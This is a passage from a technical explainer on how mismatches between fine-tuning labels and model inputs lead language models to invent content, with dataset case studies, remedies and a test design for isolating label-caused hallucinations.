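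Kaplan and colleagues then made names of intermediate similarity by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with random tokens. They measured how similar the model's internal representations of these names were to those of real cities before any fine-tuning, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. With 10,000 new facts of each kind, the loss rose with the similarity:

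| Names of the invented places | Similarity to real cities | Loss on held-out facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Pieces of real names only | 0.71 | 10.3 |

To explain the pattern, they treat the model as a memory that links a vector $k_x$ for each subject $x$, called its key, to a vector $u_y$ for each answer $y$. One training step on a new fact, with subject $x_j$ and answer $a_j$, changes the score of answer $y$ for another subject $x_h$ by:

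$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j\rangle \cdot \rho_{jh}, \qquad \rho_{jh} = \langle k_{x_j}, k_{x_h}\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\bar{u}_j$ is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities for those answers given $x_j$. The part before $\rho_{jh}$ measures how strongly the step pushes towards answer $y$. The overlap term $\rho_{jh}$ measures how similar the two subjects' keys are, so it determines which stored facts receive the push. It plays the same role as the similarity $\mathcal{K}$ in Ren's formula. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece, because the model represents the two names similarly. Learning that Loc_fcfb46ee is in Greece produces an equally strong push, but it affects the answer for Milan less because the two names' keys are less similar.

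The effects of many new facts add up. How well a stored fact survives $M$ new ones depends roughly on a ratio:

$$r_h = \frac{m_h\,\sqrt{d}}{\eta\,\sqrt{S_h}}, \qquad S_h = \sum_{j=1}^{M}\rho_{jh}^2$$

Here $d$ is the length of the key vectors, and $m_h$ is the lead the correct answer had over its closest rival before fine-tuning. The smaller $r_h$ is, the more likely the model is to forget the fact. Adding more new facts therefore does more harm if they overlap with the old ones, and facts the model knew less firmly are easier to lose. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on MaybeKnown facts fell further, as predicted, from about 64% to 43%. The derivation assumes that every new fact has a different answer, but the experiments reused the same countries. Kaplan and colleagues use the derivation only to predict which facts the model is more likely to forget.

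### Forgetting and inventing are different failures

Kaplan and colleagues count only the questions that the model used to answer correctly and no longer does. By this measure, training on a million facts about random identifiers does almost no harm, because the model still answers correctly that Milan is in Italy. The experiment did not test the model's answers about identifiers that were absent from its training data. The results of Kang and colleagues suggest that the model would probably name a country, because a million training examples answered such questions with one.

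Their evidence against the behaviour-cloning account therefore concerns the loss of old knowledge, not content that is absent from the prompt. It does not show that random case numbers in a company's labels are safe. A model that learns them may keep its general knowledge and still learn to put a case number in every apology.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to stop training when accuracy on held-out questions peaks, before the model has learned many of the unknown examples. Gekhman and colleagues caution that stopping early may work less well when a dataset covers many tasks and accuracy peaks at a different time for each.

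Developers can also drop the unknown examples. In the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, this kept held-out accuracy at 95.8% instead of 78.0%. However, identifying these examples takes a lot of computation. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million model answers to sort one dataset of short questions, and they left the adaptation to longer texts for future work. A very strict filter can also lower accuracy. Training only on HighlyKnown facts gave a test accuracy of 40.5%, while training only on MaybeKnown facts gave 43.6%, because the MaybeKnown examples improved the model's recall of facts it knew less firmly.

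Relabelling keeps the questions whose answers the model does not know but changes their labels to "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues tried this on a training set in which half the facts were unknown. The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, while the model trained on the original labels answered everything and got 43.0% right. As a share of all test questions, correct answers fell from 43% to about 36%, and wrong ones from 57% to about 22%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. After 50 passes through the training set, the relabelled model still got 61.8% of the questions it answered right, while the model trained on the original labels had dropped to 38.8%.

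Long answers are harder to relabel because a biography may mix facts the model knows with facts it doesn't. Kang and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and a second model, the reward model, scores them. The reward model can also be wrong about unfamiliar facts, so they trained it on answers from the same base model, where answers about unfamiliar subjects mostly contained errors and received low scores. The share of true facts in biographies was 64% with this method, compared with 47% with ordinary fine-tuning. It was only 53% when the reward model was trained on another model's answers.

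Two other remedies change the training method and leave the data alone. In selective freezing, developers train some of the parameters and keep the rest fixed. Language models alternate between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Kaplan and colleagues compared the options on the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

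| Training method | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| All parameters, known facts only | not applicable | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers prevented most of the forgetting because the model learned almost none of the new facts. It still learned the task, reaching 94.6% accuracy on the known training questions. But in the two larger models, Kaplan and colleagues had to restrict training further, to a single type of matrix within those layers, so developers should test this remedy on their own model.

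Self-distillation lets the model learn new facts while limiting the damage to old ones. In the version that Yang and colleagues studied, the teacher saw a worked solution that the student did not. Here, the teacher is a frozen copy of the model from early in fine-tuning, and it sees the same input as the student. The loss becomes:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{distill}}(\theta;\theta_i)$$

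$L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual loss on the labels. $L_{\text{distill}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the teacher, whose parameters are $\theta_i$, and $\lambda$ is the weight of this penalty. Kaplan and colleagues trained the teacher for one pass on known facts only and set $\lambda$ to 1. Held-out accuracy fell about 2 points from its peak, compared with 15 under ordinary fine-tuning, and the model learned nearly as many new facts.

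Methods that limit changes to the parameters, including LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, were much less effective, with held-out accuracy between 80% and 83%. A possible reason, based on the interference account, is that a limit on parameter changes protects all facts equally, while the penalty on probabilities acts directly on the answers that new facts would disturb. Penalising changes only in the teacher's 76 most likely tokens worked as well as using the whole vocabulary, but penalising changes in 76 random tokens gave no protection.

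Self-distillation and attention-only training also worked on Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions in which facts appear only incidentally. Across 15,000 training examples, factual accuracy fell from its peak by 7.4 points with ordinary fine-tuning, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. Another language model rated the answers above reference answers 50.5% of the time for ordinary fine-tuning, 52.3% for self-distillation and 47.2% for attention-only training. Repeated evaluations differed by one or two points, so self-distillation did not clearly improve the answers, but it didn't make them worse.

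Kaplan and colleagues did not test whether either method reduces invented content. There is little reason to expect it, since a model can learn to include a case number in its replies without learning any new fact about the world. If the teacher already does this, self-distillation would even help preserve the behavior.

### Errors from before fine-tuning

Language models make factual errors even when the fine-tuning labels are correct. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that pretraining leads to such errors even if every statement in the training text is true. The paper uses "hallucinations" to mean plausible falsehoods, whether or not the prompt supports them.

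The proof compares generating statements with judging them. Imagine a test that consists half of true statements and half of plausible errors picked at random. The model's own probabilities can serve as the judge, by accepting a statement if its probability is above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of plausible errors. Then:

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

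Here $\text{err}$ is the share of errors among the statements the model generates, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test statements it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements. The term $\delta$ measures a kind of miscalibration that Kalai and colleagues argue is small after general training. A person's birthday has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio of valid to erroneous statements, $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$, is small too. The model therefore generates errors at least about twice as often as it misjudges statements.

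Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues predict that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

A model can avoid these errors by abstaining, so OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. But most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing scores higher than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing survives later training because of this scoring, and they made it the focus of the version of the research that *Nature* published in May 2026, *Evaluating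 large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

A fine-tuned model may give a wrong birthday because of its training labels, but the original model may have given a wrong date too. Removing every mismatch between a dataset's labels and what the model knows will therefore not bring the error rate to zero on questions answered from memory.

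## How labels and inputs come apart in real datasets

The customer-service archive contains unsupported labels because the agents saw records that the model cannot see. Such labels can also arise when developers pair texts that weren't written as pairs, hire writers who skip or add facts, lose part of the input during preparation, or have another model write the answers. Ji and colleagues distinguish mismatches caused by data collection from those that belong to the task, as in casual conversation, where a good reply often introduces something new. Someone on the project could have noticed the mismatches caused by data collection.

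### Writers who saw more than the model

Radiologists often compare a chest X-ray with the patient's earlier scans and write down what has changed. "Heart size is stable" is a normal sentence in such a report, but a model that drafts reports from a single image has no earlier scan for comparison.

Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, looked for such comparisons in MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of about 227,000 chest X-ray reports. They read through the data and listed 18 keywords, including "unchanged", "prior", "again" and "worse". At least one keyword appears in 173,822 reports, or 76.3%.

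The true share of reports with comparisons is probably lower, because the most common keyword, "change", can appear without one. It occurs in 46% of the reports, but a phrase like "degenerative changes in the spine" only describes the spine as it is now. The paper's counts also conflict, with 65,037 reports containing "unchanged" but only 30,915 uses of the word in the whole collection. Even so, many thousands of labels refer to a scan that the model never receives.

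Models trained on these reports also make comparisons. Ramesh and colleagues show what three systems wrote about the same patient without having an earlier image. One described the outline of the heart as "stable", another called the contours of the chest "unchanged", and the third wrote that an enlargement of the heart "may have progressed". A doctor who reads "stable" may reasonably conclude that somebody compared two scans.

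To create a clean test set, a radiologist and two medical students edited the comparisons out of the reports for 2,192 images. They could delete "no interval change from prior CT". But "heart size is stable" needed a replacement such as "heart size is abnormal", because deleting it would have left the report with no mention of the heart. An editor can write that replacement only after looking at the X-ray.

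Reviewers who have the patient's file will not catch this fault, because the comparisons are correct. Reviewers with the full records will also miss it in hospital discharge summaries and in the case numbers in customer-service replies. A better check is to give a colleague only the model's input and ask them to write the label. They will not be able to tell whether a finding is "unchanged" without the earlier results in the file.

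### Pairs that nobody wrote as pairs

Many Wikipedia articles about people have an infobox, a panel with facts such as birth date and occupation. The WikiBio dataset uses these boxes as inputs and the first sentences of the articles as labels. According to *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (2021), a program paired 728,321 boxes with sentences. Wikipedia's writers wrote the sentences to introduce people to readers and had no reason to limit them to facts in the box.

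For example, the infobox for Michael Dahlquist gives his birth and death dates, his birthplace of Seattle and his occupation as a drummer. The first sentence of his article adds that he played in the band Silkworm, which the infobox does not mention. In *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues, 2019), three crowd workers judged each pair of infobox and sentence. By majority vote, 62% of the sentences contained information that a reader could not infer from the infobox.

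The workers often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.30. Dhingra and colleagues found that the workers had different ideas of what a reader can reasonably infer, so a stricter or looser rule would give a different percentage.

They also asked workers to choose the better of two sentences about the same person, and told them to count additional information as a fault even if it was true. By this standard, the workers preferred the best model's sentences to Wikipedia's. However, the sentences that the boxes fully supported tended to leave out much of what the boxes contained. Keeping only those pairs would reduce unsupported labels but might teach the model to omit facts.

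XSum has a similar origin. Its builders took 226,711 BBC articles and used each article's introductory sentence as the label and the rest as the input, so any fact the journalist gave only in the introduction is missing from the input. If faults are as common in the training set as in the 500 test articles that Maynez and colleagues checked, about 157,000 of the 204,045 training labels are faulty.

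Their study also compared summaries from four trained models with the journalists' summaries. The models added unsupported material to 63% to 72% of their summaries, and the journalists to 73%. But the models misused material from the article in 17% to 20% of summaries, compared with 7.4% for the journalists. The labels could explain the additions, but many of the other errors must have another cause. Maynez and colleagues attribute them to a poor understanding of the article.

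Their annotations are still in use. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continual training of language models, uses 1,250 XSum summaries to test whether a model can tell faithful summaries from hallucinated ones.

A company can make the same mistake with its own records if a script pairs each customer's message with the next email the company sent that customer. Some of those emails will be responses to a phone call that took place in between and will have little to do with the message.

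### Facts that crowd workers added or dropped

Even writers who are given exactly the same input as the model sometimes add or omit details. The E2E dataset contains about 51,000 pairs for training systems that recommend restaurants. Each input is a list of attributes, and each label is a crowd worker's description. One input lists a coffee shop called Cotto with English food, prices below £20, a low customer rating and a riverside location near The Portland Arms. One worker wrote that Cotto was in the city centre and left out the price. Another left out the riverside location and the English food.

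*Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) reports that workers earned two cents per description and were expected to spend about 20 seconds on each. The software rejected texts that contained unusual characters, were too short or repeated an earlier submission, but it didn't compare them with the attributes. The instructions asked workers to include every attribute, but nobody penalised those who skipped one.

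For 20% of the data, workers saw icons on a map instead of a written list. In a preliminary study, the icons had led to more natural wording but also more omissions, because some attributes are hard to draw. For example, an icon for "restaurant" is easy to overlook among icons for food and prices.

Researchers often say that up to 40% of the E2E dataset is faulty. This figure comes from a manual check of only 50 pairs, of which 30 matched, 11 left something out and nine added something. With so few pairs, the true share of faulty ones could be from about 28% to 54%. Only the nine additions, or 18%, count as unsupported content. The same check found three additions in 50 pairs from one older restaurant dataset and no faults in 50 pairs from another, so hired writers do not always produce labels this noisy.

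Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, checked the whole dataset with a script that searches for typical ways of expressing each attribute. They calculated a slot error rate, where a slot is one attribute:

$$\text{SER} = \frac{\text{added} + \text{missing} + \text{wrong value}}{\text{number of slots}}$$

The rate, measured per attribute rather than per pair, was 17.69% in the training set and 11.49% in the test set. The average training input has 5.5 attributes, so the training rate amounts to about one error per label, although some labels have several and others none. Dušek and colleagues checked 200 of the script's results by hand and found that 39 were not entirely correct.

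A model trained on this data tends to omit facts rather than add them. The simplest version of TGen, a small text generator, left out 15.77% of the attributes in the test inputs but added only 0.06%. This is surprising, since the manual check found almost as many labels with additions as with omissions. The additions may differ from one worker to the next and largely cancel out, while workers who omit the same attribute write similar sentences. Dušek and colleagues suggest another possible cause, which is that the test inputs, at 6.9 attributes on average, were longer than the training inputs.

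The problem also occurs outside restaurant data. Dušek and colleagues cite a collection of paraphrases in which only 61% of the texts contained all the intended facts and no others.

### Inputs that lost a part during preparation

A label can be fully supported when someone writes it but lose that support when software converts the files into training pairs. Developers who check only the original files will not find the problem.

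A mismatch between label and input is easy to recognise when the input is a dead or unreadable link. Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions, contains answers written by OpenAI's GPT-3. Many of its instructions refer to material on the internet, which led GPT-3 to hallucinate answers, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Alpaca-Cleaned*, the notes to a repaired version. One instruction asks for a 200-word summary of an article, but the input is only a link to a BBC page. The label begins "The recent protests in", although the link shows only that the page is a world news story. Training on such pairs teaches a model to summarise pages it has not read.

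Volunteers noticed the problem early. Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, an index of open-source projects, dates the cleaning project by the engineer Gene Ruebsamen to March 2023.

Converting a chart into text can also lose information. *Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization* (Obaid ul Islam, Škrjanec and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset whose inputs contained each chart's axis labels, values and type but not its title. A title such as "Road rage behavior among drivers in the U.S. as of 2015" supplies the subject, country and year that a summary needs. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues suspect that models without the title fill in these details from what they learned in general training.

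Adding the title to the input reduced an automatic measure of contradiction between the model's summaries and the reference summaries from 67.8% to 23.5%. However, in a manual check of 50 summaries from a model that received the title and a tidier list of values, 18 still contained unsupported information. The human-written labels had the same fault in 20 of 50 cases, so both the inputs and the labels in this dataset needed repair.

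Truncation, which cuts a text to a maximum length, has the best experimental evidence, although that evidence comes from pretraining, the general training before fine-tuning. Developers usually join all the documents into one long text and cut it into pieces of equal length, such as 2,048 tokens. A cut can separate the line of a program that defines a name from the lines that use it, so the model trains on those later lines without the definition.

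In *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2024) avoided these cuts by packing whole documents into training sequences. Their method places the longest documents first and puts each one into the fullest sequence that still has room for it. It cuts only documents longer than the sequence limit. For code, this increased the number of sequences by 0.0028%.

They trained two models with 7 billion parameters on the same code, one with the usual cuts and one with the packed documents. Both then wrote programs for two standard sets of exercises, and a program checked the results for undefined names:

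| Programs with undefined names | Usual cuts | Packed documents |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 5.10% | 2.41% |
| MBPP | 9.52% | 3.97% |

This is strong evidence because the code and the type of model were the same, and counting undefined names requires no human judgement. Results for ordinary text were less consistent. Packing made summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles more faithful, but on XSum it made no clear difference for models trained on 2,048-token pieces.

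Cuts in the training data can do harm even when the model later receives a complete input. Ding and colleagues show this with a sequence of zeros and ones. The first symbol is random, and each later symbol copies it with probability $p$. One model learns from complete sequences, and another from sequences without their first symbol. Both then see the first symbol of a new sequence and predict the second. If $p$ is 0.9, the model that learned from complete sequences correctly gives a probability of 0.9 to a repeat of that symbol. The other treats the first symbol as one of the unreliable copies, so it gives a repeat a probability of only:

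$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.82$$

More training data doesn't help, although the difference shrinks as the models see more of the sequence. A model fine-tuned on incomplete inputs may similarly rely too little on complete ones. In the text experiments, the models trained on packed documents were also better at following a passage that contradicted what they had learned before. With 2,048-token pieces, they gave the passage's answer 51.0% of the time, compared with 45.6% for the models trained on documents cut in the usual way.

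Ding and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, but similar errors can occur there. If the training software cuts off the last pages of a contract, the label may still summarise them. If text recognition fails on a scanned delivery note, the input is blank while the label includes the delivery date. When a customer sends a photo of a receipt, the company's export may keep only the message, leaving the order number in the agent's reply without a source.

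De-identification, the removal of names and other personal details, causes a mismatch if it affects only the input. If software replaces Mrs Keller's name in her message with a placeholder, the input no longer supports a reply that begins "Dear Mrs Keller". Removing details from the labels as well avoids this but can leave gaps in the text. One report in MIMIC-CXR, whose publishers removed personal details, contains the phrase "Comparison made to prior study from" with no date after it.

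### Labels that another model wrote

Developers increasingly use a language model to write the labels because it is cheaper than hiring people. The labels then contain whatever the model made up. Instructing the model to use only the supplied text does not prevent this.

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often six models from 2023 contradicted a source text or added information to it. The models answered everyday questions using three passages per question, described businesses from a structured record and customer reviews, and summarised news articles. Two annotators marked the errors in each of the 17,790 responses, and a third reviewed cases where they differed considerably. The first two agreed on whether a response contained an error for 91.8% of responses.

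Overall, 43.1% of the responses contained at least one hallucination. The shares for each model and task follow from the published counts:

| Responses with hallucinations | Questions | Business descriptions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8% | 26% | 6% |
| GPT-4 | 5% | 28% | 8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 52% | 86% | 46% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40% | 95% | 31% |
| Llama 2 70B | 32% | 84% | 22% |
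| Mistral 7B | 38% | 93% | 65% |

RAGTruth collected these responses to train and test hallucination detectors. The percentages show how many labels would have been faulty if a developer had used the responses for fine-tuning. They don't apply to current models, but the differences between tasks are still a useful warning. GPT-4 was fairly reliable with questions and news, so a developer who had checked only those would have missed that more than a quarter of its business descriptions contained errors.

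Empty fields caused some of these errors. When a record had no value for Wi-Fi or reservations, some models wrote that the business did not offer them. Niu and colleagues counted this as unsupported, because the records used "False" or "No" when the answer was no. Company databases are full of empty fields, so a model that writes labels from them could introduce the same error thousands of times. Longer answers also contained more errors. In question answering, the longest third of responses averaged 0.87 hallucinated passages each, compared with 0.21 for the shortest third.

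In the chart study, Obaid ul Islam and colleagues directly tested what happens when such content gets into the labels. They took AutoChart, a chart dataset they considered free of unsupported content, and inserted a sentence written by GPT-2 at a random place in its summaries. A model fine-tuned on the original summaries produced no hallucinations in 50 outputs. When the model was fine-tuned on the summaries with added sentences, 27 of 50 outputs contained unsupported information. The comparison shows that the added sentences caused the hallucinations, but GPT-2's sentences are much cruder than a current model's errors, so the size of the effect may be different for those errors.

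The opposite happens when the model-written text is the input. In relation extraction, a model lists the facts that a text contains. Developers can create training pairs by giving a language model a list of facts and asking it for a matching text. Given "Ted lives in New York", the language model may add that the city has 8.4 million inhabitants. If the task includes population figures, the label lacks a fact that the input contains.

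In *The Effects of Hallucinations in Synthetic Training Data for Relation Extraction* (2024), Rogulsky, Popovic and Färber simulated this by deleting one fact from every label that had at least two and leaving the texts unchanged. The trained model found 73.9% of the facts in new texts, down from 93.0%. Of the facts it listed, 91.4% were correct, down slightly from 93.1%. The model learned to omit facts because its labels left out some of what the texts contained, whereas the model in the chart study learned to invent facts from labels that went beyond the input.

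The symptoms in a model's output can therefore help to locate the fault in the data, and different people are in a position to find it:

| How the mismatch arose | Typical symptom in the output | Who could have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| The writer saw more than the model | Comparisons with scans nobody supplied, invented case numbers | A radiologist or agent who tries to write the label from the model's input alone |
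| A script paired existing texts | Plausible background details, such as a band or an election year | The engineer who wrote the script, by reading a sample of pairs |
| Crowd workers added or dropped facts | Missing attributes, occasionally a wrong one | The person who wrote the instructions and the acceptance checks |
| Preparation removed part of the input | Summaries of unread pages, undefined names in code | The engineer who runs the export, by comparing finished inputs with the original files |
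| Another model wrote the labels | "No" for empty fields, unsupported details in long answers | The person who chose the labelling model, by checking a sample from every task |

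## Finding out whether the labels are to blame

Invented details in a model's output are only a clue that its labels are to blame, because models also invent details for other reasons. If the customer-service model invents case numbers, the company can look for the cause by giving several models the same inputs and counting the invented numbers in each model's replies.

### Building the test set

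The test inputs should leave out the field being tested, such as the case number. Any case number in a reply is then invented, so nobody has to judge whether it is correct.

Developers can sometimes find inputs that lack the answer among the training examples they discarded. Vargas, González Coene and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of LLaMA fine tuning on hallucinations for name entity extraction*, trained models to extract disability percentages and compensation amounts from Argentine court rulings. A search program selected passages from each ruling, but some passages didn't contain the value in the label. The researchers dropped these examples from the training data and used their passages to test whether the models would invent a value.

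Otherwise, developers have to write the inputs. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) created support tickets that gave the priority and the number of earlier contacts but had "call audio not transcribed" in place of the customer's words. A second version of each ticket included the transcript. Both versions are necessary because a model that refuses every request would score perfectly on the incomplete tickets.

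The gap should also look the way it does in real use. *AbsenceBench* (2025) reports that models notice missing content much more reliably when a placeholder marks where it should be. If the company's live inputs have no case-number field, a test with "case number: none" in every input would be too easy.

The inputs should cover every type of customer and message, since faulty labels can affect the model's answers for just one type. They should not come from the training data, because the model may have memorised the right number for those inputs.

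### Comparing four models

The company then generates replies from four models, with the same instructions, output format and decoding settings:

- the original model, with a prompt that describes the task
- the model fine-tuned on the full archive
- the original model fine-tuned on a small subset, perhaps 500 pairs, that someone has cleaned by hand
- the original model fine-tuned on the same subset before cleaning

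Comparing the original model with the fully fine-tuned one shows whether fine-tuning introduced the fault. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, had models summarise 120 financial texts that contained no amounts of money. The original model, Mistral 7B, included an amount in one summary. After fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples of financial writing, it did so in 116. A version with further training on financial questions and calculations did so in 108. For a text that gave only a 142% rise in a company's data-centre revenue, both fine-tuned models wrote that revenue was "USD 1.3 billion".

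Fine-tuning clearly caused these inventions, but Li and Liu did not check how many labels contained unsupported amounts. We therefore can't tell from their results whether the cause was faulty labels or another effect of fine-tuning.

Retraining the model on a cleaned subset of the data can show whether the labels are to blame. *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023) describes this comparison on a full dataset. A keyword search found references to earlier reports, which the model had never seen, in 43.0% of its outputs. The researchers deleted all sentences with such references from the labels and trained the model again, which reduced the references by 99.8%. However, they used the same search to clean the labels and to count the errors, so the count would miss any phrase that the cleaning had missed.

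The uncleaned subset controls for the amount of training. Without it, a company that compared 500 clean pairs with 10,000 uncleaned ones could mistake an effect of size for an effect of cleaning. When Li and Liu increased their financial examples from 1,000 to 3,500 of the same kind, the share of summaries flagged for invented amounts fell from 82.5% to 64.6% across all their test inputs. Part of the drop came from a new fault, in which the model repeated one sentence until it ran out of space.

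Finally, someone reads a few hundred labels and counts how many contain a case number that the input lacks. Test results should be compared with the rate for similar inputs. If 80% of replies to complaints contain such a number, but only 60% of all replies do, the right comparison for a test made up of complaints is 80%.

### Reading the results

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Only the models trained on uncleaned labels invent values, at roughly the rate in the labels or above | The labels |
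| The original model invents values as often as the fine-tuned one | A fault from before fine-tuning, or a prompt or output format that demands a value |
| The original model rarely invents values, but both subset models often do | Faults that the cleaning missed, or another effect of fine-tuning |
| The rate changes sharply with the decoding settings | The settings, often in combination with the labels |
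| The errors are mostly about general facts that the original model could not recall | Missing knowledge |

Vargas and colleagues found a fault that predated fine-tuning. When a passage lacked the requested value, the original Llama 2 7B's rate of inventing an answer was 48 percentage points higher than the fine-tuned version's. Cleaning the labels cannot remove a fault like this, although training on good labels may reduce it.

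The output format can also cause hallucinations without any fine-tuning. Usman asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 how people had reacted to a social-media post, but gave it only the number of replies. The model invented a reaction in 2% of trials when it answered in free text, and in all 40 trials when it had to fill in a form with a required field for sentiment. It never invented one when the form allowed "insufficient evidence" as an answer. If the company tests the original model in free text and the fine-tuned one with a form, it may blame the labels for hallucinations that the form caused.

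To check the decoding settings, the company runs the test once with plain sampling and once choosing the most likely token at every step. If the model invents numbers with plain sampling about as often as the labels contain them, the labels are the underlying cause, even if always choosing the most likely token raises the rate. If hardly any labels contain a number and the model invents numbers only with very random sampling, the settings are the main problem.

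Missing knowledge cannot explain an invented case number, because no model could have learned that number in general training. The company can test whether the original model could answer a question about plug adapters by asking it repeatedly, as Kaplan and colleagues did with 20 runs per question.

### Putting the missing field into the input

The company can also add the real case number to each test input. If the fine-tuned model copies it, supplying the number in live use may solve the problem. If the model still makes up a number, the result is harder to interpret, because the training inputs never contained this field and the model was not trained to use it. The company should then also add the field to the inputs of the small training subset and repeat the test.

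Li and Liu's results show that a model can keep inventing values when real ones are available. They also tested models on another 120 texts that did contain amounts. The model trained on financial writing produced flagged amounts for 69.2% of these texts, compared with 96.7% of the texts without amounts. The version with extra training on calculations did so for 91.7% of the texts with amounts and 90.0% of those without.

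These rates may be too high because the automatic counter made mistakes when the input contained amounts. It flagged the original model's summaries of 14 of 40 extracts from real company reports, but Li and Liu checked the summaries and found that the model had copied the figures correctly.

*Pragmatic Radiology Report Generation* (2023) had the same problem after it added the doctor's reason for ordering the scan to the input. The model copied details of earlier procedures from the doctor's reason, and the counter still recorded them as hallucinations. After any change to the inputs, the counter has to compare each value with the new input.

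### Errors that the labels do not explain

Even when the labels are faulty, some of the hallucinations may have another cause. Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026), in *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, studied models that mark entities in a text, such as people, organisations and chemicals. They defined a hallucinated entity as a marked passage where the human annotators found no entity.

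A large language model labelled the training texts, and the researchers fine-tuned a smaller model, XLM-RoBERTa, on its labels. They then had both models mark the same test texts, for which they also had human labels. For each error by the smaller model, they checked whether the labelling model had also made an error at that place:

| Error by the fine-tuned model | Labelling model also wrong there |
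|---|---|
| Wrong start or end of an entity | 81.1% |
| Missed entity | 78.9% |
| Hallucinated entity | 63.4% |
| Wrong type of entity | 55.1% |

More than a third of the hallucinated entities were therefore in places where the labelling model had been right. This suggests that the smaller model inherits omissions more directly than inventions. But the percentages do not measure inheritance exactly. They could overstate it, because a difficult sentence can cause both models to make errors independently. They could also understate it, because the smaller model could learn an error pattern from the training labels and repeat it in a sentence that the labelling model got right.

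Training the same model on human labels gives clearer evidence. On the OntoNotes dataset, XLM-RoBERTa reached an F1 score of 82.0 when trained on human labels and 65.5 when trained on the language model's labels. F1 combines precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100. The language model that produced the labels scored 66.2. Most of the shortfall therefore came from the labels, even if some individual errors did not.

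As a remedy, Merdjanovska and colleagues ignore suspicious labels during training. The loss becomes:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\ell_i$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the usual loss for token $i$, and $N$ is the number of tokens. The weight $w_i$ is 0 if the model's prediction differs from the label and the model's confidence in that prediction is below a threshold, and 1 otherwise. One version applies this rule only to tokens not labelled as entities, where the labelling model may have missed an entity. Another applies it only to tokens labelled as entities, which may be hallucinated or have the wrong type.

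The best version for each of four datasets raised XLM-RoBERTa's average F1 score by 1.2 to 1.6 points, a small gain compared with the 9 to 17 points that separated human labels from the language model's. Using a single threshold for all types of error lowered the score on OntoNotes by 10 points.

The best version to use depends on which error is most common in the labels, so developers still need to check a sample by hand. The experiments covered only models that classify words, and the method may work differently for models that write text.

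### Scores that reward copying faulty labels

Developers often evaluate a fine-tuned model by measuring how closely its outputs match a set of test labels. *References Matter* (2025) reports that 79% of the summarisation papers it surveyed used ROUGE, one such measure. *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* (2024) points out that using such measures means assuming the labels contain no errors. But test labels usually come from the same archive as the training labels and have the same faults.

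Suppose a 40-word label includes the sentence "Your case number is 48210937". A model that writes the same reply with a wrong number matches 39 of the 40 words and scores 97.5 on ROUGE-1. A model that leaves out the five-word sentence scores only 93.3, although its reply contains nothing false.

If the label has no case number, the second model scores 100 and the first scores 93.3 because of its extra sentence. When 60% of the labels contain case numbers, the model that invents one in every reply averages 95.8, and the model that never does averages 96.0. The score hardly distinguishes them, and if slightly more of the labels contained case numbers, the inventing model would score higher.

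Dhingra and colleagues used human ratings of outputs from 16 models on 1,100 WikiBio examples to confirm the problem. BLEU and similar scores agreed poorly with the ratings when the labels contained facts missing from the infobox. The test for invented case numbers avoids this problem because it needs no labels.

Trained hallucination detectors have a different bias. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) reports that they tend to reproduce the hallucination rate of their training data. One detector, trained on examples of which 96% contained hallucinations, found too many in answers that were mostly clean. Another, trained on RAGTruth, found too few. For identifiers, a program that searches the input for the exact string is more reliable. Where the company needs a detector, someone should check a sample of its decisions by hand.

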